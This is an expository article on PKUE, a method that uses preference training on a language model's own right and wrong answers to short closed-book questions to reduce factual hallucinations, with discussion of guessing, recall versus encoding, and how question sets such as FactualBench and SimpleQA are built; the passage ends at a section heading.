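# Training language models on preferences among their own answers to short factual questions

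## The method in outline and the terms it needs

Preference training on short factual questions is a way to reduce the number of false statements a large language model makes. It starts from the common observation that a model that answers a factual question wrongly will often answer it correctly on another try. The trainer collects several of the model's answers to one question, checks each against a stored correct answer, pairs a right answer with a wrong one, and adjusts the model so that it favours the right one. The stored answer is used only for checking, so both answers in the pair are the model's own. The central example is PKUE (Precise Knowledge Utilization Enhancement), which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* and test mainly on two Chinese chat models, Qwen2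 and Baichuan.

The errors at issue are factual hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements that a model makes about the world. They are hard to catch because they are fluent. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, in July, June and January. The true date is in autumn, but nothing in an answer like "15-06" shows that it is a guess.

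### One question from start to finish

One of PKUE's training questions, translated from Chinese, is which club from Ligue 1, the top French football league, won the league's first Champions League title in the 1992/93 season. The standard answer, the reference answer stored with the question, is Olympique de Marseille. Marseille beat AC Milan 1–0 in the final in Munich in May 1993.

Zhang and colleagues put this question repeatedly to Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a 2024 chat model with about seven billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the model has retained from its training text. Three of the answers appear in the paper. The first names Marseille. In the second, AC Milan wins in 1992/93 and Marseille wins its first and only title a year later. The third names Ajax of Amsterdam, with the claim that no French club won the title that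 season. The second answer has the right two champions in the wrong order, since Milan lost the 1993 final and won the next one.

The model had no search engine or documents to consult. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named this set-up "closed-book question answering", after exams that students must take from memory. A closed-book question is one that the model must answer from its parameters alone.

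The grader is the model or rule that judges whether an answer matches the standard answer. In PKUE, the grader is a language model that reads the question, the standard answer and one candidate answer, then writes a short analysis and ends with a verdict. The Marseille answer passes and the other two fail. The Milan answer contains the word "Marseille", so a simple search for that word would have accepted it, but PKUE instructs the grader to consider only the part that answers the question, and that part conflicts with the standard answer. A refusal, which is an answer such as "I don't know" that states no fact, also counts as incorrect.

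The trainer then forms preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same question, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Here the Marseille answer is the chosen one in two pairs, one with the Milan answer and one with the Ajax answer. A question yields a pair only if the model got it right at least once and wrong at least once, so three wrong birthdays, as in the DeepSeek example, would yield no pairs.

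*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the training rule that PKUE applies to these pairs. DPO changes the model's parameters to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It measures this change against a frozen copy of the model from before training, which discourages the model from drifting far from that copy.

A single pair changes the parameters very little, and the main training run on Qwen2 used about 85,000 pairs. The training is meant to produce a model that answers "Marseille" when a user asks once, without repeated sampling or a grader.

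The usual alternative to DPO is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers and uses no rejected ones. For this question, SFT would make the sentence about Marseille more probable, but the probability of Milan or Ajax could fall only as a side effect. Zhang and colleagues chose DPO because it trains on both the preferred and the rejected answers.

### Where the different answers come from

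One model with fixed parameters can give three incompatible answers to one question because of how it produces text. It works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, picks one token, which is added to the text before the model computes new probabilities for the next.

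Sampling means picking at random according to the probabilities, and a small difference early on can determine the rest of the answer. In the original Chinese, the Marseille answer and the Milan answer both open with "In the 1992/93 season". The Marseille answer then restates the question before naming the club, while the Milan answer continues directly with "Italy's AC Milan". After that, the model was continuing a text in which Milan had already won, so a Marseille title could fit only in some other year.

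The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of each successive token. For any question, a model therefore defines a probability distribution over all the answers its vocabulary can spell out. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Most have a probability close to zero, and many of the rest say the same thing in different words. The useful quantity is therefore the total probability of all answers that name Marseille, compared with the total for those that name some other club.

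Temperature controls how random the sampling is. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the most probable tokens, and a high one flattens the distribution so that less probable tokens come up more often. At the low extreme, greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Zhang and colleagues sampled Qwen2 eight times per question at a high temperature, 1.4, because they needed both right and wrong answers to the same question. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that temperature changes how widely the decoder explores an existing distribution, not the model's knowledge. DPO changes the distribution itself, and the change persists whatever temperature the user later sets.

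### Why a model can hold a fact and state another

To answer a closed-book question correctly, a model must have the fact stored in its parameters (encoding) and produce it when asked (recall). *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the rock band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may complete that fact correctly when the question starts from Oasis but fail when the question starts from the club and asks for the band. An ordinary accuracy score counts this failure as an error without showing whether the model lacked the fact or failed to recall it.

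Calderon and colleagues tested encoding by giving each model the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears, and recall by asking about the same fact in several ways. The strongest models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without writing out reasoning before the answer. The facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training text, so the encoding figure would probably be lower for more obscure material. Even so, the gap between encoding and recall is wide, and PKUE is meant to narrow it.

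Part of the explanation may lie in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. At each token, the model is penalized by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is small when that probability is high and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

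Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, use the question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" to show how training a model to predict text affects its factual accuracy. The cellist was born in Paris. A model that almost always continues with "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but it incurs a huge loss whenever the training text uses other words, because it gave those words almost no probability. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica, has a lower loss because it gives at least some probability to whatever the text contains.

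To see how lopsided this can get, suppose the training text answers the question in ten wordings, all true and equally common.

| Model | Probability of each true wording | Chance of a false answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9% for one, one in a million for each of the other nine | at most 0.1% | about 12.4 |
| B | 5% | 50% | about 3.0 |
| C | 10% | 0% | about 2.3 |

Model B is wrong half the time and still scores far better than Model A, which is almost never wrong. But Model C, which covers every true wording and puts no probability on false ones, has the lowest loss of all, so pre-training does not reward falsehood as such. It penalizes a model much more heavily for covering too few true wordings than for error, and a model that has not matched its training text closely can end up like B. Tian and colleagues link the problem to models that underfit the training text and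 to questions the text does not cover.

Kalai and colleagues reach a related conclusion without relying on next-token prediction. They treat pre-training as matching a distribution of text, and prove that well-trained models should be expected to make some errors even if every training document is true. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the rate of false answers after pre-training should be at least the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur exactly once, the model should be expected to answer falsely on at least a fifth of birthdays.

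Kalai and colleagues' bound concerns facts that the model had little chance to learn, which PKUE can't reliably supply by sorting the model's own answers. The smearing that Tian and colleagues describe can also affect facts that the text states many times. In those cases the correct answer already has a fair share of the probability, so sampling can produce it and a preference pair can make it more likely. Sampling will still miss some stored facts. *Inside-Out* documents questions on which a model ranks the correct answer above every wrong one yet never produces it in 1,000 attempts, so eight samples would hardly ever include it.

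### From biographies to short questions

Preference training for factual accuracy began with longer texts. In 2023, a few months after DPO appeared, Tian and colleagues had a model write several short biographies of the same person, estimated what share of the claims in each was true, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the more accurate biography in each pair. Zhang and colleagues turned to short questions in a February 2025 preprint, *Self-Memory Alignment*, partly because biographies have no single standard answer, which makes their claims easier to misjudge. "Memory" there meant the knowledge that a model has from pre-training. When the work appeared at a conference that November, the method was called PKUE, and "knowledge utilization" had replaced "memory". The conference version also objects that a single biography mixes true claims with false ones, so the chosen one may well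 contain errors. At least one later line of work keeps the short questions but not the fixed pairs. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models on closed-book questions with online reinforcement learning, in which the current model keeps producing new answers and earns a reward for each correct one. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average relative to its starting level, while DPO on fixed pairs gained little in the same comparison.

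Zhang and colleagues claim that practice on short questions improves a model's use of the knowledge it already has. They also claim that the benefit spreads to multiple-choice tests, the detection of false statements, general writing and reasoning, and even tests in English after training in Chinese. They expect this because many other tasks depend on the basic ability to draw on stored knowledge.

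The first part is hard to establish because the grades add information from outside the model. Training would push a model towards Marseille just as strongly if it had guessed the answer as if it had the fact stored. Zhang and colleagues credit a model with the relevant knowledge if at least one of its eight answers is correct, because they consider the range of possible answers too large for lucky guesses. That reasoning is persuasive for their question about the chemical formula of phenylalanine, but less so for the Marseille question, which names the league and so leaves about twenty clubs, only a few of them well known abroad. Higher accuracy on the training questions would therefore prove little, and the evidence has to come from questions about facts that never appeared in training. Evidence for the second part has to come from tasks that look nothing like a quiz.

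## What short questions reveal about a model's knowledge

A quiz question is a useful probe of stored knowledge because two answers to it differ in little besides correctness. If the question asks when Bentley was founded, the answers differ mainly in the year. Biographies of the same person can also differ in length, tone, order and choice of facts, and a grader's preference may rest on any of these. Short questions are also easier to grade. The grader compares one answer with one standard answer, while grading a biography requires splitting it into separate claims, sometimes hundreds, and checking each one.

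In practice, answers to short questions still vary a little in qualities other than correctness. Zhang and colleagues print several answers from Qwen2 to a question asking for the English name of a bull-headed race in the game *World of Warcraft*. One correctly gives "Tauren". Another gives "Ogres", then lists "High Hill Ogres", "Hill Gazelle" and "Mountain Goliaths" before returning to "Ogres". The second answer is wrong, long and confused, so a model that learns to avoid it may be learning to avoid rambling as well as error.

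### Why the model has to write its own answer

Multiple-choice and yes/no questions are even easier to grade, but a model is more likely to get them right by luck. A model with no relevant knowledge gets about half of all yes/no questions right, and a quarter of those with four options. The usual remedy is to estimate the share of lucky guesses and subtract it. *CLADE* (2026) does this for a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had to pick the disease that matches a drug from five candidates. On facts missing from the drug's Wikipedia article, the model was right 25.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from blind guessing. If the model knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses blindly on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + 0.2(1 − *k*). Solving for *k* gives about 6%, so *CLADE* attributes most of the model's correct picks to luck.

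This correction works only if the guesses are blind. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public, on events that took place after the models' release. They first asked three OLMo 2 models each question in open form, eleven times per model, and removed every question that any of them ever got right. On the remaining questions, the largest model still scored about 44% in multiple choice, where blind guessing among four options would give 25%. The correction would imply that the model knew a quarter of these facts, though it could not have read about any of them. More likely, general knowledge made some of the options look implausible. Scores rose with model size, from about 33% for the smallest model, so the problem probably gets worse as models improve.

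Even without guessing, multiple choice would test whether a model can recognise the right answer, while PKUE is meant to improve recall. Calderon and colleagues found a large difference between the two when they asked about the same facts in opposite directions, as in the Oasis example. With free answers, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the direction of the original text but only 74% in reverse. This weakness did not show up with multiple choice, where the reverse questions were no harder, and were easier for nine of the thirteen models.

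### One answer against the best of eight

An experiment on Baichuan1, an older Chinese chat model, motivated PKUE. Zhang and colleagues had the model answer each question once at a low temperature and eight times at a higher one. Averaged across twenty subject areas, it got about 48% of questions right on the single attempt and about 72% right at least once in the eight attempts. The second figure, which they call "best of eight", was higher than the first in every area.

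| Subject area | One answer | Best of eight | Gain as a share of initial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and entertainment | 24% | 38% | 18% |
| Biography | 27% | 51% | 33% |
| Politics and law | 44% | 62% | 32% |
| History and traditional culture | 42% | 69% | 47% |
| Physics, chemistry, mathematics and biology | 50% | 84% | 68% |
| Medicine | 73% | 94% | 78% |

One test question asks who finally subdues the Yellow Brow King, a demon in the classical novel *Journey to the West*. The standard answer is the Maitreya Buddha. At low temperature, Baichuan1 named the novel's hero, the monkey Sun Wukong. At high temperature, it named the child god Nezha in one answer, Sun Wukong again in another, and Maitreya in a third. The third answer adds that the demon captured the monk Tang Seng and that Maitreya came in person, details that fit the novel and make a lucky guess unlikely.

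The table by itself is weaker evidence than this example. The best of eight answers will beat a single answer for almost any model that varies its answers, including one that only guesses. The gap is evidence of unused knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds the gap that guessing would produce.

### How much luck could explain

Zhang and colleagues infer that the model has the fact from one correct answer in eight. This inference is weaker when there are fewer plausible answers, because a model that guesses uniformly among *N* answers has a probability of 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)⁸ of being right at least once in eight tries.

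| What the question asks for | Plausible answers | Right on one try | Right at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major organ | 10 | 10% | 57% |
| A year within two known decades | 20 | 5% | 34% |
| A national capital | 200 | 0.5% | 4% |
| A person in a crowded profession | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.08% |

So the inference is sound when the answer is a name, but poor when it is a year. A model that has retained only that Bentley dates from the early twentieth century has a fair chance of producing 1919 in eight tries. Questions with few plausible answers seem to be common in FactualBench, the question set that Zhang and colleagues built for PKUE. They print twenty examples, one from each named subject area. Five ask for a year, and three others ask for an organ, a country of origin and a Chinese dynasty. Twenty examples are too few to estimate the proportion in the whole set.

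Assuming uniform guessing also underestimates how often a guesser can be right, since some answers are correct far more often than others. If one of the twenty answers is correct for 40% of the questions, and the model gives it 40% of the time and spreads its other guesses evenly over the remaining nineteen, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight tries rises from 34% to about 53%, averaged over the questions.

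In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of informed guessing on real question sets. Their baseline ignores the question and lists answers from the set's training portion, most common first. For some models, this list contained the right answer more often than repeated sampling from the model did. In an abstract of the same work, Honovich and Levy (2025) name EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions, as one where a list like this matches or beats sampling with far fewer attempts. The same test on FactualBench would show how much of Baichuan1's 24-point average gain a guesser could get.

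Film shows the smallest gain of any subject. Film questions often ask for the name of an actor or director, which is hard to guess, so this pattern would appear if the gains came from guessing. It would also appear if the model had never stored most of the film facts, so the differences between subjects don't show which explanation is right.

A stricter test counts how often the model is right. *When to Trust Context* (2025) takes 32 samples per question and calls a fact "maybe known" if at least 30% are correct and "highly known" if at least 85% are. A model guessing uniformly among twenty answers would reach 30% on only about two questions in a million. One correct answer in eight, or 12.5%, would fall well below the 30% threshold.

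Zhang and colleagues' counts suggest how much depends on the choice of threshold. Before training, they sampled Qwen2 eight times on each of 500 test questions. It got 160 wrong every time and 127 right every time. Of the remaining 213, it answered 38 correctly exactly once. If Qwen2 had guessed uniformly among twenty answers whenever it lacked the fact, then alongside the 160 questions it always missed, there would be about 67 that it got right once. The actual 38 is well below that, so it can't usually have been guessing with odds that good. Luck could still explain many of the 38, but probably not most of the questions it answered correctly several times.

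Counting correct answers cannot distinguish knowledge from a guess that the model always makes. For example, the standard answer to a FactualBench question about where bamboo shoots originate is China. A Chinese model that answers "China" to every question about the origin of an Asian food would be right eight times out of eight, even if it had stored nothing about bamboo.

### Testing a fact from several sides

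Calderon and colleagues deal with habitual guesses by testing each fact with several questions, some of which reverse the relation. A habitual guess that happens to be right in one direction won't answer the question in the other. For example, the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. A direct question gives the band and asks for the bassist, and a reverse question gives the bassist and asks for the band.

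Their definitions build on a *question grade*. For each question, the model gives eight responses at temperature 1, and the grade is the number of correct responses divided by the total number of correct and incorrect ones. Refusals and answers at the wrong level of detail are left out, so three correct responses, one incorrect response and four refusals would give a grade of 0.75. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5.

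A fact is *encoded* if the model can either complete the truncated Wikipedia passage with it or give it in answer to a question placed at the end of the passage. One success is enough because reliably reproducing the fact in either task is evidence that the model has stored it. The model *knows* the fact if it can also do without the passage and correctly answer two direct and two reverse questions, with the questions in each pair worded differently. It must answer all four because a fact it can recall for only one form of question is not reliably available.

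The models answered the knowledge questions both with and without thinking, which here means writing out reasoning before the answer. Together the tests sort facts into five profiles. Calderon and colleagues ran the tests on 13 models, using 2,150 facts. The table shows the results for two of the strongest models and for Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller one.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 12B |
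|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 35.3% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 32.8% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 7.4% |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 23.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

Obscurity reduced recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages and 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Wording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests.

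The encoding figures may be somewhat too high, because a strong model could sometimes infer the answer from clues in a passage of about a hundred words. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing answers that are hard to guess and by testing encoding with thinking turned off. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, reproduced only 14% of the facts from the same passages, so the passages don't simply give the answers away. But this comparison is weaker evidence for models that are better at using clues.

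For PKUE, the smaller models are more relevant than GPT-5, since Qwen2-7B lies between Gemma 3 4B and 12B in size. Those two models had encoded 43% and 64% of the facts. They had encoded but could not directly recall about 33% and 40% of all facts. If Qwen2 is similar, better recall could fix a large part of its errors, but another large part would come from facts it never stored. The comparison is rough, because the Gemma models answered questions from English Wikipedia and had to pass all four of them.

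The effect of thinking is further evidence that models store facts they fail to recall. With thinking, models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. If thinking mainly helped models work out answers from other facts, the difference should be smaller, especially since none of these questions requires several steps of reasoning.

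More varied answers could also have produced some of this improvement. To check, Calderon and colleagues separated *availability*, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight, from *robustness*, being right nearly every time. Variety can raise availability, but it can't make a model consistently right. The models trained to think improved on both. Gemma 3 models of 4B parameters and up, which were only prompted to think, improved in availability but became less robust. Best of eight measures only availability, so it would have shown Gemma's improvement but not its loss of robustness.

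### Facts that sampling doesn't reach

Repeated sampling can also understate a model's knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge present in a model's internal computations but not in its answers. They score the answers to a question and measure knowledge as the share of all pairs of one correct and one plausible wrong answer in which the correct answer scores higher. A share of 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

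The result depends on where the scores come from. *External* scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to text, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of generating "True" when prompted to judge whether the answer is correct. *Internal* scores can use the model's hidden states, which are lists of numbers it computes while producing its output. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is correct. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if an internal score ranks the answers better than every external score does, by more than chance variation would explain.

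The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions. To limit guessing, they kept only questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and left out types with few possible answers, such as capitals and professions. Each model gave 1,000 answers per question at temperature 1, and the researchers added the standard answer if it was missing. The probe ranked answers better than the best external score for all three models and all four types of question. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

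One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. "Volvo" got 1.2%, and "Volvo Buses", the standard answer, had a probability near zero and never appeared in the 1,000 samples. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Generation probability ranked the correct answer higher in three of them, and the probe did so in all eight. Under PKUE's rule, one correct answer in eight tries would show that Gemma has the fact, but at 1.2% per try it would produce one only about 9% of the time. Even that would be weak evidence, since "Volvo" is in the question.

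For about 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the standard answer above every wrong answer even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. For 7.2% of all questions, the model also never gave a correct answer in any other wording, and the standard answer had a probability below 1%.

A probe's accuracy is not always evidence of stored facts, because the probe may judge an answer wrong by detecting that the model is unsure of it, without any trace of the right answer. On facts about entities that occur only once in the training text, Ye and colleagues found that the smallest OLMo 2 model scored 54% in multiple choice, while a probe of its hidden states scored 84%. The two scores measure different things, and the probe's could partly reflect uncertainty. Gekhman and colleagues' ranking test is harder to pass by detecting uncertainty, because the correct answer has to score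 higher than all the alternatives to the same question. However, their probe could have learned in part to favour answers that look like database entries, because its correct training examples matched the database's answers word for word, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature.

The same experiment shows how far repeated sampling can overstate knowledge. With greedy decoding, the three models answered 21% of the questions correctly on average. At least one of the 1,000 samples was correct for 44%, so by the reasoning behind best of eight, the models would know the answers to about twice as many questions as they normally get right. But choosing the sample that the probe scored highest raised accuracy only to 24%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that guessing may explain much of the remaining gap, although a better probe might also have found more correct answers. When they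 added the missing standard answers to the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32%. A method like PKUE could not mark the answers behind those extra eight points as chosen, because they would not be in its samples.

With only eight samples, the two kinds of error can look the same. A model that has stored a fact but produces it on only one try in twenty will answer correctly at least once in eight tries 34% of the time. A model guessing blindly among twenty years will do so just as often, so no grader can tell the two apart from the answers to that one question. Qwen2 probably guessed the answers to some of the 38 questions it got right exactly once, and it has probably stored the answers to some of the 160 it never got right.

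## How the question sets are built

PKUE needs tens of thousands of questions. Each must have a single correct answer and ask about a fact that was probably in the model's pre-training text. Zhang and colleagues took the facts for FactualBench from Baidu Baike, a large Chinese online encyclopedia. Developers commonly include encyclopedias in pre-training text, so that text probably contains the facts in a widely read entry.

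### From encyclopedia entry to question

Zhang and colleagues started with millions of entries and used language models for most of the later work.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Keep entries with over 500,000 views | 89,658 entries |
| Drop descriptions under 100 characters and cut long ones at 800 | 64,315 entries |
| Have GPT-4 write up to three questions per entry | 192,927 questions |
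| Have a classifier label each question by subject | 192,927 questions |
| Have GPT-4 pick out poor questions, and remove them | 181,176 questions |

Their example is the entry for Forrest Gump, which has 1.9 million views. An entry for Daniel Taylor, with 6,000 views, fails the first step. "Chair" has enough views, but its description is too short. The upper limit is 800 characters because models make more mistakes when working from long texts. The Forrest Gump entry produces three questions: which actor played him (Tom Hanks), which author's novel the film is based on (Winston Groom), and what his IQ is (75).

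GPT-4 was allowed to write fewer than three questions per entry, but it almost never did. Three for every entry would make 192,945, and the actual total is only 18 fewer. Some of the shorter descriptions are little over 100 characters long and probably didn't contain three facts worth asking about.

For each question, GPT-4 also wrote a standard answer and three wrong ones. PKUE's main training runs don't use the wrong answers, which is probably for the best. For example, one question asks which geologist named the Pleistocene epoch, and the standard answer is the British geologist Lyell. Two of the three supposedly wrong answers also name Lyell and change only his nationality.

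The subjects are very uneven in size. Film and entertainment supplies 54,690 questions, about 30% of the set, while high technology supplies 460.

### Four kinds of bad question

In a trial run, Zhang and colleagues found four common faults. One is that some questions are too obscure. A question about a little-known person is useless to PKUE if the model never stored the answer, and the threshold of 500,000 views is meant to exclude such questions.

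Another fault in a question is having more than one correct answer. An example in PKUE's grading prompt asks for the representative works of the poet Li Bai, and many different lists would be acceptable. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a less obvious example, the year in which the Ming emperor Zhu Qizhen took the throne. He took it in 1435, lost it, and took it again in 1457.

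The standard answer can also be wrong, either because GPT-4 misread a difficult entry or the entry was out of date. The grading prompt seems to contain such an error. It gives the first season of the crime series *Castle* as the main work of the American actress Hattie Winston, who is much better known for the sitcom *Becker*.

Finally, a question may make sense only to someone who has the entry open, usually because it contains a pronoun, abbreviation or name that could refer to several things. Zhang and colleagues accept an ambiguous name if it nearly always refers to the same thing. That exception may be why their printed examples include "In which year was Soho Bar founded?", which gives no city or country.

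The last step in the table was supposed to remove what the earlier ones had missed, but GPT-4 received only the question, without the entry or the standard answer, so it could not detect wrong standard answers. Its instructions were to reject unclear questions, questions with more than one answer, and questions that gave no date when asking about facts that can change.

This filter removed 11,751 questions, or 6%. In a check of 1,000 of the remaining questions, about 86% were high quality, which implies that roughly 25,000 poor questions are still in the set. Even if every question it removed was poor, the filter caught less than a third of the poor questions.

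A question with a wrong standard answer does no harm if the model never gives that answer, because the question then yields no preference pair. It does harm if the model gives that answer some of the time. FactualBench dates the start of the Opium War to 1840, as Chinese histories usually do, and lists 1839 among the wrong answers, though many histories in English use that year. A model that wavers between the two would learn to prefer 1840. This would raise its test accuracy as if it had gained knowledge, when it had only changed which convention it follows.

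Zhang and colleagues set aside 3,462 questions for testing, with 150 to 202 from each named subject. Human annotators used the encyclopedia entries to rewrite faulty questions and answers in the test set, but not in the 177,714 training questions.

The 14 models tested on the repaired questions in 2024 scored between 39% (Llama-3-8B) and 76% (DeepSeek-V2). Qwen2-7B scored 56%. GPT-4 scored only 66% on questions it had written itself, because it wrote them from the entry but had to answer them from memory. The models did worst on film, the subject that dominates the training set. They averaged 33% on film questions, against 84% on medicine, even though every film question comes from a popular entry.

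### SimpleQA and its repair

Sets built for testing reverse several of these choices. The best known is SimpleQA, created at OpenAI and described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). It has 4,326 questions, all written by people. One asks for the name of the woman the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985, a fact that would be too obscure for FactualBench.

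The questions are deliberately difficult. Their writers saw four answers to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. In this method, called adversarial collection, writers search for questions that a particular model answers incorrectly. It could have produced a set that was hard only for OpenAI's models, so Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, compared with 38.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

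The writers also had to make sure that each question had one indisputable answer. They could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so they had to ask for the city or the company. If they asked when something happened, they had to say whether they wanted the year or the full date. Asking for a full date also makes guessing much harder, since two decades contain 20 years but about 7,300 days.

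Answers also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in the series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season. Every question had to be answerable by the end of 2023, so that models trained on text up to that date could be compared fairly. FactualBench also excludes facts that can change, but a permanent fact can still be too recent for a model to have learned. For example, one question asks when China's National Financial Supervisory Administration opened. The answer is 2023, which a model whose training text ends in 2022 can only guess.

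A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer, and Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the two answers agreed and its sources came from at least two websites. They then gave 1,000 of the questions to a third person. They found faults in 2.8% of these questions, not counting grading errors and the third person's own mistakes. For example, a question about when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at a fair in Vancouver had two right answers, 2014 and 2015.

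SimpleQA sorts answers into three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. PKUE has no separate grade for refusals.

A question set can have a low error rate and still be unrepresentative. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found that 119 of the SimpleQA questions were about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Many of the similar questions seemed to come from the same writer, and the researchers suspected that the writers' incentives were the cause. They cut the set to 1,000 questions and tracked the F1 score of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as they did so. F1 combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

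| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates, in two passes | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict use by AI developers | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove or correct questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
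| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The website restrictions matter because a rare fact may appear on only a few sites. If those sites block AI developers, a model may get the fact wrong only because its developer followed the restrictions.

Numerical answers needed a range because the original grading required a match to the last digit. For the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, the standard answer is 8,282, and the repaired version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Changes like this raised the same Gemini model's score on the same questions by almost two points.

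Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, because of ambiguity or conflicting sources. That is four times the error rate Wei and colleagues estimated, probably in part because of the order of the steps. When choosing among similar questions in earlier steps, Haas and colleagues had preferred ones that three strong models all got wrong. Models are nearly always marked wrong on a question whose standard answer is wrong, so this preference favors faulty questions. If 3% of questions are faulty and every model misses them, while all three models miss half of the sound ones, then about 6% of the questions that all three miss are faulty. Stricter checking may explain the rest of the difference, or the original estimate may have been too low. Anyone who selects for difficulty runs this risk and has to check the answers after the selection as well as before it.

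### When models write the test

Machines can write good test questions, but a machine-written set needs much heavier filtering than FactualBench had. He et al., at Alibaba, generated 10,000 Chinese question-answer pairs from Wikipedia and similar sources. They discarded about 3,700 because four strong models all answered them correctly. Fixed rules and a language model with access to search results then eliminated another 2,840. Two people separately researched each remaining question, a third settled disagreements, and about 3,000 questions were left.

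The result, Chinese SimpleQA, is much harder than FactualBench. GPT-4 answered about 45% of its questions correctly, compared with 66% on FactualBench. The best model in late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 63.8% on Chinese SimpleQA.

WikiProfile, the question set used to test encoding and recall, is also machine-written. Calderon and colleagues sampled 10,000 English Wikipedia pages and had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose up to three names, dates or places from each. A suitable choice was hard to guess, would not change, and was the only possible completion of the preceding text. They kept 5,000 of the resulting candidates, balanced by topic and type of answer.

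Each fact then needed a direct and a reverse question. The filter could use Google Search at this stage, so it could find a second correct answer that the original page did not mention. If any question about a fact failed, Calderon and colleagues dropped the whole fact. About 2,200 facts remained, and a manual check removed fewer than 2%, which left 2,150 facts with ten questions each.

This pipeline rejected more than half of its candidates, while FactualBench's final filter rejected 6%. Manual checkers rejected few questions, which suggests that the extra strictness worked, although people who check questions one at a time can miss faults too. Stricter filtering also leaves fewer questions. At this pipeline's rejection rate, FactualBench would have about 85,000, still more than enough for PKUE's smaller training runs, which used 24,000.

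### Popular facts and rare facts

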